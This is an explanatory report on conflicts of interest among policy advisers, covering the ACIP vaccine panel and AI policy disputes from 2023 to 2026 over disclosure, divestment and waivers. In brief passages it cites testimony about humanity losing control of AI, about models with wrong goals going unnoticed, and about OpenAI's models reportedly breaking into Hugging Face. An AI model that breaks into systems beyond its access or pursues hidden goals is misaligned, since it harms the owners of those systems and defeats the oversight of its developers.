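Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that on March 16, 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of the replacements Kennedy had appointed from serving. Murphy found that Kennedy had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such panels to be balanced, and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. He also set aside the new committee's votes, including those that weakened recommendations for COVID-19 vaccines and for hepatitis B vaccines for newborns.

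The administration appealed only the ruling on the appointments. At a hearing on October 6, some appeals judges questioned whether Murphy had justified blocking the 13 members. ACIP had not met since his ruling and had canceled two meetings. The administration's lawyer said the order was stopping Kennedy from rebuilding the committee.

The dismissal clearly deprived ACIP of its existing members' experience and let Kennedy choose the people who then weakened the recommendations. It led less directly to the halt in meetings, which followed from how he chose the replacements and how the court responded. Different appointments might have survived a legal challenge.

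Its effect on public trust is much harder to establish. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children, a change that Murphy also blocked. Geigner (2026), a critic of Kennedy, writes that there was no sign the new committee had requested the cut. In June President Trump tried to bring the US schedule closer to Denmark's by executive order. A poll taken after these events would reflect reactions to all of them, and the change affected the whole country, leaving no region for comparison.

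Even a clear rise in trust would not prove that the dismissal had worked. The old committee had few declared financial conflicts, so the new one would deserve more trust only if it gave better advice. If Murphy was right about the replacements' qualifications, people had reason to trust the new committee less.

### Whether beliefs, careers and causes count

Kennedy's remark about paradigms touches on a long-running dispute in medicine over nonfinancial interests. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) examined 206 publications on the subject and found that 96 percent treated such interests as conflicts of interest. Of those, about three-quarters recommended that journals or institutions manage them, usually with more than disclosure.

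The 96 percent figure exaggerates the agreement. Bauer and colleagues searched a medical database for articles indexed under "conflict of interest", so, as they acknowledge, they probably missed authors who discuss strong opinions without calling them conflicts. Also, 45 percent of the publications were editorials, letters and other opinion pieces, and the quantitative studies mostly checked journals' policies and whether authors followed them. Counting these publications shows what people in the field think, but not how much a belief distorts research.

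Those who want to count nonfinancial interests argue that ambition, rivalry and ideology can bias work as much as money can. A researcher committed to a theory may choose analysis that supports it or play down results that don't. David Horrobin argued in the *BMJ* in 1999 that nonfinancial conflicts are more serious than financial ones. Bauer and colleagues cite three articles about abortion that a publisher retracted. Several authors had declared no conflicts despite their links to anti-abortion organizations, and reviewers later found errors in the data analysis.

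That case also supports the other side, since the reviewers could identify the errors without knowing the authors' affiliations. The dissenters in the review argue that all researchers have beliefs and ambitions, so a definition of conflicts of interest that includes them becomes another word for bias. They add that such interests don't push consistently in one direction, and that declaring them could expose someone's religion, sexuality or family illnesses. Some fear that long lists of personal views would distract readers from financial ties or give institutions an excuse to exclude people with unusual opinions. Rodwin also objects to extending the concept to opinions.

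Bauer and colleagues unintentionally show how broadly nonfinancial conflicts can be defined. A team led by Miriam Wiersma independently reviewed the same subject and reached similar conclusions. Wiersma's team listed its own history of arguing for those conclusions as a nonfinancial conflict. Bauer and colleagues had no such history and said their review therefore supported the conclusions even more strongly. By that standard, anyone who publishes a view on a question has a conflict the next time they study it.

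Nonfinancial interests are a serious problem for expert advice because, according to many of the reviewed articles, people who know a field well usually have strong views about it. Those with the fewest nonfinancial interests tend to know the least. An AI researcher may believe that advanced systems are dangerous because she has spent ten years testing them. She can't sell that belief as she could sell shares, and recusing her for it would penalize her for reaching a conclusion. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a study of FDA committees, discusses "intellectual bias" separately from financial conflicts because a member may hold a fixed view with no money at stake.

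One published proposal would require a declaration only when an interest is pertinent, substantial and unlikely to change. Under this test, a researcher would not normally declare their religion but might for a study of assisted dying. The test keeps declarations few, but strong views on AI risk would still easily meet its criteria.

It seems more practical to separate beliefs from relationships and positions. An adviser can disclose that she sits on the board of a campaign group, and can resign from it. She can also step aside when a committee assesses the work of a rival or close friend. Rules about relationships and positions give a committee something definite to check, without requiring anyone to judge which opinions are too strong.

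### Balancing a committee

The usual compromise for the beliefs that remain is to appoint people who disagree, so that members can challenge each other's assumptions and the committee keeps its experts. Calvert's argument about biased advisers supports this up to a point, because a legislator learns more when advisers with opposite leanings agree than when allies do.

But balance is hard to define. Kennedy said that the old vaccine committee enforced a "narrow pro-industry orthodoxy" and presented his new members as independent. Murphy found that Kennedy's selection broke the law's balance requirement. Counting opinions can also give a weakly supported view the same standing as a well-supported one, so members' qualifications matter as well as the variety of their views.

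Balancing the opinions on an AI panel is a poor substitute for recusal when members share a financial interest. Two members might disagree completely about the chance of a catastrophe while both own shares in the same developer. Their disagreement would help a legislator judge the risk, but both would have a financial reason to oppose a rule that hurt the company.

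## Cases from AI policy, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can count thousands of votes by committees that review drugs and vaccines. AI policy has no comparable record, only a few public disputes in which someone disclosed an interest, gave it up or kept it under a waiver, and others argued about whether that was enough.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, founded by Dan Hendrycks, published a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. More than 500 academics and industry leaders signed it. Two months later Elon Musk launched the AI developer xAI, and Hendrycks became its safety adviser. Hendrycks told Time that year that he held no equity in xAI and took a $1 annual salary to avoid conflicts of interest.

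The newsletter of Hendrycks's center had warned that a new company from Musk would probably increase competition and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks said the warning still stood, but he expected xAI to become a leading developer anyway and preferred to advise it. Because he had no shares, he could not profit from a rise in xAI's value. He still had a reason to stay on good terms with Musk, because he could not make xAI safer if Musk ignored him.

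The conflict that drew criticism involved SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required AI companies to take steps to prevent their models from causing catastrophes. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill with two other groups. Hendrycks played a big role in drafting the bill, according to *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024).

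Gray Swan, a startup Hendrycks had co-founded, launched publicly in mid-2024, during negotiations over the bill. Within days, Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill*, called it a compliance company whose tools "seem positioned to provide the type of auditing data the bill would require". On this account, Hendrycks had helped write a bill that would bring his own company customers. But Gorrell also reported that Wiener had contacted the center, which set up its lobbying arm partly in response. Hendrycks therefore doesn't seem to have sought out a legislator to create a market for Gray Swan.

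Gray Swan (2024) responded on July 25 that it had no position on SB 1047, would never be a compliance auditing company, and would not design products to meet the bill's auditing requirements. It also announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity.

The denial weakened the charge but did not disprove it. A young company can change its plans, and outsiders could not hold Gray Swan to this one. A law that made developers more worried about safety could also have increased demand for security products unrelated to audits. But the bill had not passed, and nobody knew how much business it would create or which companies would get it. After Hendrycks gave up his stake, he no longer stood to gain either way.

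The divestment could remove a financial motive only from what he said afterward, not from the advice he had already given. His center published its statement on extinction more than a year before Gray Swan launched, which suggests that the stake was not the source of his concern. The stake may still have influenced narrower choices, such as how much auditing the bill should require.

Supporters thought the sacrifice was large. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that favored SB 1047, credited Hendrycks with a reputation for being "incorruptible" and said he "gave away" about $20 million in equity after "trolls" used it against him. The post relied on anonymous supporters of the bill. Gray Swan's statement gave no value for the stake and didn't specify whether he would sell or donate it, which affects how much he gave up. Shares in a private startup have no market price, so the $20 million is at best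 an estimate. In a comment on the blog, one reader objected to the passage about Hendrycks's reputation.

Hendrycks used the same remedy again in November 2024, when he became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers, for $12 a year and no equity. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Dan Hendrycks* (April 2025) still listed him as an xAI adviser on $1 a year. These arrangements kept his financial interests small, but he had unpaid ties to several companies that new AI rules could affect.

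An adviser can also influence the company. Musk endorsed SB 1047, while OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Astral Codex Ten guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for Musk's endorsement. A critic could instead describe Hendrycks as a company adviser promoting a bill that his company supported. His salary and lack of shares don't help show which description is right.

The legislature passed the bill 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. His stated reasons did not involve Gray Swan, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether the divestment worked.

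Supporters of SB 1047 made a similar complaint about the other side. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, had argued against the bill in a Fortune article, which members of Congress then cited. According to Astral Codex Ten, neither Fortune nor those members mentioned that she had founded a billion-dollar AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. Newsom named her to a group of AI advisers the day he vetoed it. Readers had reason to want to know about her ownership stake, as they did about Hendrycks's ties to Gray Swan, though neither interest makes the expert's arguments wrong.

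### Jacob Coxon and the New York hearing

Unlike Hendrycks, who gave up his shares after critics had found them, Jacob Coxon gave his up before anyone had complained. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Employees must stay six months before any stock vests, according to Axios' *Scoop*, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told the reporter.

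Axios contrasted Coxon with researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably had vested stock. Nobody had pressed Coxon to forfeit his stock, so his sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than Hendrycks's. Axios did not give the stock's value, so the size of the sacrifice is unknown. The forfeiture also can't explain why people listened to him, because his resignation post already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported the forfeiture.

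Coxon also still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. That equity might lose value if his warnings led to strict rules, or gain value if frightening claims make AI products seem more powerful, as some skeptics think. Bad publicity for Anthropic alone might help OpenAI as a competitor, but Coxon didn't single out Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its rivals, and that he worried about what competitive pressure would do later.

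Reactions to Coxon's post mostly concerned his sincerity and his message. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, as did Senator Bernie Sanders, who said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. Fortune also noted that skeptics regard such warnings as a way for companies to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon had denied in advance that his post was a "marketing stunt". Obsolete, which covers the AI industry, dismissed theories that his popularity was manufactured, arguing that no artificial campaign could get more than 100 million views in a day. That argument about how the message spread doesn't rule out a financial motive. The stock he forfeited does address that concern, but only for Anthropic.

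On October 5 Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills from its speaker, Julie Menin. He appeared at her request, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026). *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) describes his testimony as voluntary, while two other former insiders appeared under subpoena: Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June because of a Pentagon contract he opposed.

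Coxon told the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Kokotajlo testified that companies were already poor at noticing when a model had the wrong goals and would soon get much worse. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also appeared and stressed the benefits of their systems and their focus on safety (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*).

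Council members could therefore hear former and current employees on the same day and compare their advice more easily. But Menin had invited a well-known advocate of regulation to a hearing on her own bills. Forfeiting stock doesn't address that kind of selection, and a subpoenaed witness can still be biased. Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner had also publicly broken with their former employers, so each had a reputation to protect.

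Coxon testified that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". A legislature could ask the companies for their review records to check these claims, but it could not verify his estimate of the chance of losing control in the same way.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Organizations have conflicts of interest too, and these can be harder to see than one person's shares. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a test of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. On December 20, OpenAI, which had funded the test, announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2 percent of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0 percent.

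Epoch added an acknowledgment of OpenAI's support to its paper on the day of the o3 announcement. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a contractor argued that Epoch should have told both the public and the people who worked on the problems. More than 60 mathematicians had helped create the problems. According to The Decoder's account of the post, the mathematicians still didn't know about OpenAI's involvement after the o3 announcement, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work.

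Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), he said that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but not to a separate "hold-out" set that Epoch would use for independent checks. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material. Besiroglu said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until about the time o3 launched. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the public presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development.

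The funding alone would have been less of a concern. But OpenAI could also see most of the benchmark before its own model was tested on it, and the contract let OpenAI delay disclosure of the arrangement. That control over disclosure raises a similar worry to a sponsor's right to review results, which reduced trust the most in the survey by Barrios and colleagues.

Earlier disclosure could have changed both the work and its reception. Mathematicians who knew about the sponsor could have declined to contribute or asked for a written promise about training. Reporters could have asked who had seen the problems. By the time the acknowledgment appeared, the contributors had finished their work and the o3 score was about to make headlines.

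In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. In a later description of its work, Epoch AI conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models", and committed to owning future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access to them.

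Those structural changes do more than disclosure can, because if a model does as well on problems its developer has never seen, readers don't need to guess how far to discount the score. The hold-out set serves the same purpose as the second measurements in the Gujarat pollution trial, though Epoch was still completing the set when the dispute broke out.

### Anthropic's gift and the money on the other side

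On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, had founded it in November 2025. The group supports transparency requirements for developers and export controls on AI chips, and it opposes federal laws that would override state rules without providing stronger safeguards.

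Anthropic named itself as the donor from the start, so the dispute was never about secrecy. Critics already suspected the company of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. In late 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and crypto, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and that the resulting state laws were hurting startups. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts the company's spending on lobbyists since 2023 at just over $5.1 million.

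Anthropic answered this kind of charge when it announced the gift. It said the policies were not for its own benefit, because "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also said transparency rules should cover only developers of the most powerful models, which would spare smaller companies.

That exemption answers the claim about startups well, provided the final law keeps it. The reply is weaker on other points, since a company that already publishes safety reports may spend less than its rivals to comply with a reporting duty. Export controls on chips would also hold back Chinese developers, who compete with Anthropic. But a policy can benefit both the public and the company that pays to promote it, so evidence that Anthropic would gain does not show that the policy is bad.

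Opponents of strict rules had more money. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political network that supports lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026. Its main super PAC, which can raise unlimited sums for election campaigns, had received $75.8 million by the end of June. Fearn (2026) reports that the largest individual backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna. Seven OpenAI employees had given money to Guardrails Alliance, a group formed partly to oppose Leading the Future.

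The table combines Fearn's figures with those in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | What the recipient favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | Safety rules |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First | $1 million | Safety rules |
| Five other Anthropic employees | Public First | More than $2 million | Safety rules |
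| Seven OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | More than $215,000 | Safety rules |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million of a promised $50 million | Lighter regulation |

The seven OpenAI employees are unusual because, if they own shares in the company, as AI researchers often do, they gave money to promote rules that might lower the value of those shares. Their gifts would then be a sign of altruism, at least to anyone who believes that safety rules would hurt OpenAI.

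Two rival groups each spent millions on the race for New York's 12th Congressional District. One, linked to Public First Action, backed Alex Bores, who favored AI safety rules, and the other opposed him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Voters who knew only that AI money was involved could not have told the two campaigns apart. They needed to know which companies and executives had paid and what those donors wanted, and even then they had to judge the policies for themselves.

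### Philanthropists and suspected funders

Some of the money behind AI safety advice comes from philanthropy rather than AI companies. Gorrell's article on Hendrycks noted that his center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy. This grantmaker has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with available resources. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows to work on technology policy in congressional offices.

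A philanthropist can pay for policy staff without profiting from the laws they work on. The concern is that a funder with strong views about extinction can influence which experts a legislator meets every day and which problems those experts consider urgent. Legislators' offices, in turn, get technical help they might not otherwise be able to afford. Colleagues can learn from a disclosure who pays a fellow's salary, but not whether the fellow agrees with the sponsor. A fellow could recuse herself from matters that affect the sponsor's grantees, but if the worry is her outlook on AI risk in general, she would have to avoid the subject she came to work on.

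In September 2026, Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who called the movement's ideology "dangerous", and says opponents of regulation were using the movement to discredit wider concern about AI. These attacks treat a belief as a disqualifying interest, and none of the four remedies can remove a belief.

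Suspicion about funders can also be mistaken. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had worked on California's AI safety law, and Nathan Calvin, who worked there. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with parties that had a competing commercial interest (Fortune, 2025). An earlier newspaper report said that OpenAI seemed worried about money from Musk and other rivals but had offered little evidence for it.

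Encode accused OpenAI of intimidation, while Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Both can be right about the process, since an ordinary legal request from a large company may still frighten a small organization. Legislators have a legitimate interest in knowing who funds an advocacy group. But if opponents seek that information through the courts, small groups may decide not to advise legislatures, even if they have nothing to hide.

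### David Sacks and his waivers

Sacks's case shows how much can remain in dispute after a very large divestment. He co-founded Craft Ventures, an investment firm, and became President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto as a special government employee, a temporary status that let him keep his job at the firm. By March 2025, he and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). That June, Axios (2025) reported on a White House memo showing that he was also divesting from large AI companies, including xAI and Meta.

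He didn't sell everything, and the White House gave him waivers to work on policies affecting the rest. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the crypto waiver in a letter to the government's ethics office (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). In the waiver, the White House acknowledged that his work could affect the value of his investments, but reasoned that his remaining stakes in private crypto companies were less than 3.8 percent of his investment assets and therefore "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect his work.

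A small percentage of a large fortune can still be a lot of money. If his investments were worth $1 billion, for example, 3.8 percent would be $38 million. Warren noted that his financial disclosure form was not public, so outsiders could not check the White House's figures.

In November 2025 The New York Times reported that Sacks still held 708 technology investments, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His public filings did not give the value of those stakes or say when he had sold others, according to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*. The count could overstate or understate his financial interest, because hundreds of tiny stakes may matter less than one large one, and "ties to AI" could describe almost any technology company. Without the values, readers could not tell how much his sales had reduced that interest.

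Sacks's lawyers called the article a misunderstanding of a role that Congress had designed to bring private experts into government, and said months of reporting had produced no evidence of wrongdoing. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called on him to resign. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert, told NPR that the waivers were a "sham" and "like a presidential pardon in advance", because they let him do things that would otherwise break the conflict-of-interest law. Sacks said on his podcast that "it's actually cost me a lot of money to serve", according to the same story, carried by The Public's Radio.

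Sacks may well be right about the cost, and what he gave up is evidence about why he took the job. But his incentives while he did it depended on what he still owned. He also said that the ethics office had concluded he had no conflicts, but an official without any conflict would not have needed a waiver. In the crypto waiver, the White House had written that the decision was ultimately its own, and Warren said it was unclear whether the ethics office had supported it.

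Sacks's role was unpaid, but that made little difference because he could still earn money at Craft. Special government employees may keep outside income like this, but in exchange they may work no more than 130 days a year for the government. In September 2025 Warren and seven other members of Congress wrote to Sacks to ask how many days he had worked. In the letter, released by Senator Warren's office (2025), they calculated that he would have reached the limit on July 25 if he had worked every business day. The White House said it counted only the days he did the job, and Craft said he was splitting his weeks to stay under the limit.

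Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, was among the critics who cared less about Sacks's money. He opposed Sacks's efforts to override state AI laws and told NPR, "it's not he's got these conflicts. My bigger problem is his judgment." If Sacks favored rapid AI development because he believed in it, selling all 449 stakes would not have changed the policy Bannon disliked.

Sacks resigned as AI and crypto adviser in March 2026, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which writes reports and recommendations. According to the profile, 12 of the council's 13 members are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle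 (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*).

The White House said the council brought together the country's leading figures in science and technology. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists told R&D World that it was rife with conflicts of interest. The council has no formal decision-making power, and its members know the industry. But if members recused themselves from questions that affected their own companies, few would be left to discuss AI. Because their companies compete, members might expose some of each other's self-serving advice, but probably not when the whole industry shares an interest.

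### Legislators who own AI shares

People who receive advice can also have conflicts. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, opposed SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten first gave an ordinary explanation, that she represents San Francisco and has many friends and donors in technology. It then asked whether her investments, which were weighted toward AI, had influenced her, but it called this idea conspiratorial and offered no evidence for it.

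An adviser's disclosure can't correct for a legislator's own interest. A senator who owns shares in an AI developer may welcome reassuring testimony and look hard for faults in alarming testimony, even if the witness has no conflict. Most research on disclosure assumes that the recipient wants the right answer.

In an August 2026 letter mainly about President Trump's trades, Senator Warren and other members of Congress wrote that they all supported banning members from trading individual stocks, to avoid conflicts "or even the appearance of conflicts" (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Such a ban would stop a member from buying AI shares just before a favorable vote. But unless it also required members to sell shares they already owned, a member with a large holding would still have the same reason to protect it.

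Even a ban on owning individual stocks would leave some exposure. In her letter about Sacks, Warren listed an S&P 500 index fund among his possible crypto interests because such funds invest in some of the companies concerned. By that standard, any legislator with an ordinary retirement fund has an interest in AI. One bill usually has little effect on such a fund, so a sensible rule needs a threshold. The dispute over Sacks's 3.8 percent suggests that people will disagree about where to set it.

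### What trust would have been otherwise

In each of these cases, the remedy dealt with one interest, and supporters and critics then disagreed about how much the others mattered. Hendrycks gave up his stake and still faced doubts about the praise he got for doing so. Coxon forfeited stock in one company but still owned stock in another. Sacks sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of investments, and critics focused on the ones he kept.

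Knowing whether a remedy raised trust requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Public opinion is a poor substitute. A poll on SB 1047, with wording both sides had agreed on, found Californians in favor by 62 percent to 25, but most of them had probably never heard of Gray Swan. In September 2026 Forlini cited a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. By then they might have heard Coxon's warning, the heads of several AI companies agreeing that development should slow down, and the administration's attacks on effective altruism, so nobody can tell from that figure how much Coxon's lost stock mattered.

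The cases are also a skewed sample. An adviser who quietly sells her shares before first meeting a legislator may never appear in the news, and neither may one who keeps her shares without anyone noticing. Reporters mostly hear about a remedy when it fails to end an argument, so famous cases will make remedies look less effective than they are if many conflicts end quietly. They will also make remedies look more common than they are if many interests stay hidden.

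Researchers could answer part of the question by surveying legislative staff. They could show everyone the same excerpt from Coxon's testimony and randomly vary what each person learns about his finances. One group would learn nothing, another that he forfeited his Anthropic stock, and a third both that he forfeited that stock and that he kept his OpenAI equity. The differences between the groups would show how much each fact changed their trust in him, but not whether that trust was warranted.

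## Which rules AI advisers face now, and which the evidence supports

Because of their different roles, Hendrycks and Coxon decided for themselves what to give up, while federal law required Sacks to sell investments or get waivers. A researcher who gives the same advice to a House committee, a senator's aide and a federal agency can face different rules each time, or none.

### What advisers must declare or give up

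The US House of Representatives' "Truth in Testimony" rule requires witnesses from outside government to submit a CV before testifying to a committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). They must also disclose any federal grants or contracts, and any money from foreign governments, that they or any organization they represent received in the past 36 months and that related to the subject of the hearing. Finally, they must say whether they are a director, officer, adviser or other fiduciary of an organization with an interest in that subject.

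The rule doesn't mention shares, stock options, or money from companies and private foundations. Someone who advises an AI developer for $1 a year has to declare the post, but someone who owns $1 million of its stock and has no position there doesn't have to declare the stock.

Witnesses before the U.S. House of Representatives must state on the *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* whether they represent themselves or an organization. The answer affects what they must disclose. A professor who testifies for herself, for example, doesn't have to list her university's federal contracts. Witnesses also judge for themselves which money relates to the hearing's subject. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, by the government watchdog group POGO, examined 21 appearances before the House Foreign Affairs Committee by experts from one Washington think tank. The experts reported no relevant money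 from foreign governments for 14 appearances and some, in varying detail, for six. The form for the remaining appearance was missing.

Committees should publish these declarations at least 24 hours before the witness testifies, but they can publish them as late as a day after members have heard the advice.

The table compares this rule with those for other roles.

| Role | Must declare | Must give up or stay out of |
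|---|---|---|
| House witness | Related federal and foreign-government money, and fiduciary posts | Nothing |
| Senate witness | No chamber-wide duty, though a committee can ask | Nothing |
| Witness before a California committee | No general duty to declare shares or funding | Nothing |
| Registered federal lobbyist | Clients, issues, fees or spending, and political contributions | Nothing |
| Adviser to a federal agency | Financial interests, often on a confidential form | Matters that affect those interests, unless there is a waiver or exemption |
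| Member of the EU's AI scientific panel | Interests, in a public declaration | Ties that compromise independence from AI providers |

Lobbying laws cover few expert advisers. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, someone counts as a lobbyist only if a client or employer pays her, she makes more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of her work for that client over three months. Committee testimony and written answers to a legislator's specific questions don't count as lobbying contacts. Registered lobbyists report who pays them, but not which shares they own. California's Political Reform Act also requires paid lobbyists and their employers to register, but owning stock doesn't make an expert a lobbyist.

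Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code, the law behind Sacks's waivers, is much stricter. Under it, executive branch employees, including part-time expert advisers, commit a crime if they work on a particular matter that affects their own financial interests. The ban also covers the interests of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer, and any organization the adviser is negotiating with for a job. Unvested equity counts too, since a government decision could change what the adviser eventually receives.

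Section 208 also has gaps. Regulations exempt small holdings and diversified funds, and officials can grant waivers. The law doesn't cover people whom an agency appoints to a committee to represent an industry, or people who advise Congress.

The EU's scientific panel, which helps enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, has the strictest entry requirement. Article 68 of the AI Act requires members to be independent of any AI provider and each to publish a declaration of interests. An expert with equity in a developer would probably have to give it up before joining. But the article doesn't cover money from a philanthropist with a strong view of AI risk.

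The International AI Safety Report, a research review chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, influences legislators but doesn't advise any particular one. It lists its contributors' affiliations, which show who employs them but not what shares they hold or grants they receive.

Informal briefings are the largest gap in the rules, because even the House rule applies only to hearings. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) describes one that Sanders arranged for September 16, 2026. The speakers were the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated how OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. The article does not suggest that any of the three speakers had a hidden interest, but no rule required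 them to disclose one to the senators.

### What the White House accord asks of auditors

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

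The companies promised to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". Since the company decides what its controls are meant to do, an auditor could approve weak controls that work as designed.

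The accord set no dates, but on December 3 the six companies agreed to deadlines, which The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) lists. Each company will hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for its controls by January 31, 2027, so the auditor may start work a month before those standards exist. The commitment on board oversight is less firm. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), a Reuters story.

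None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. Each company also chooses its own auditor, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the trial there changed the rules.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord for not defining who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. If a firm helped design the controls it later audits, its objectivity is questionable. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to undergo independent quality review, and she suggests accreditation where appropriate. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she could profit if companies followed this advice. Anyone can check her claim that the definitions are missing against the two-page accord, so it needs little discounting. Her view that accreditation would help is harder to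 check and deserves a second opinion.

### How evaluators describe their own independence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is one of the best-known candidates for this kind of work. It says it takes no funding from frontier developers, according to Axios' *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for this but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

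Refusing a fee removes one reason to please the developer, but METR still needs the developer's permission for access, and Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. In return, METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on them.

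This is a kind of review right, the tie that reduced trust the most in the survey by Barrios and colleagues. In this case, some evidence suggests that the arrangement left room for criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published under the same terms, agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which an evaluator that only wanted to be invited back could have left out. Readers still can't check either judgment against the redacted evidence.

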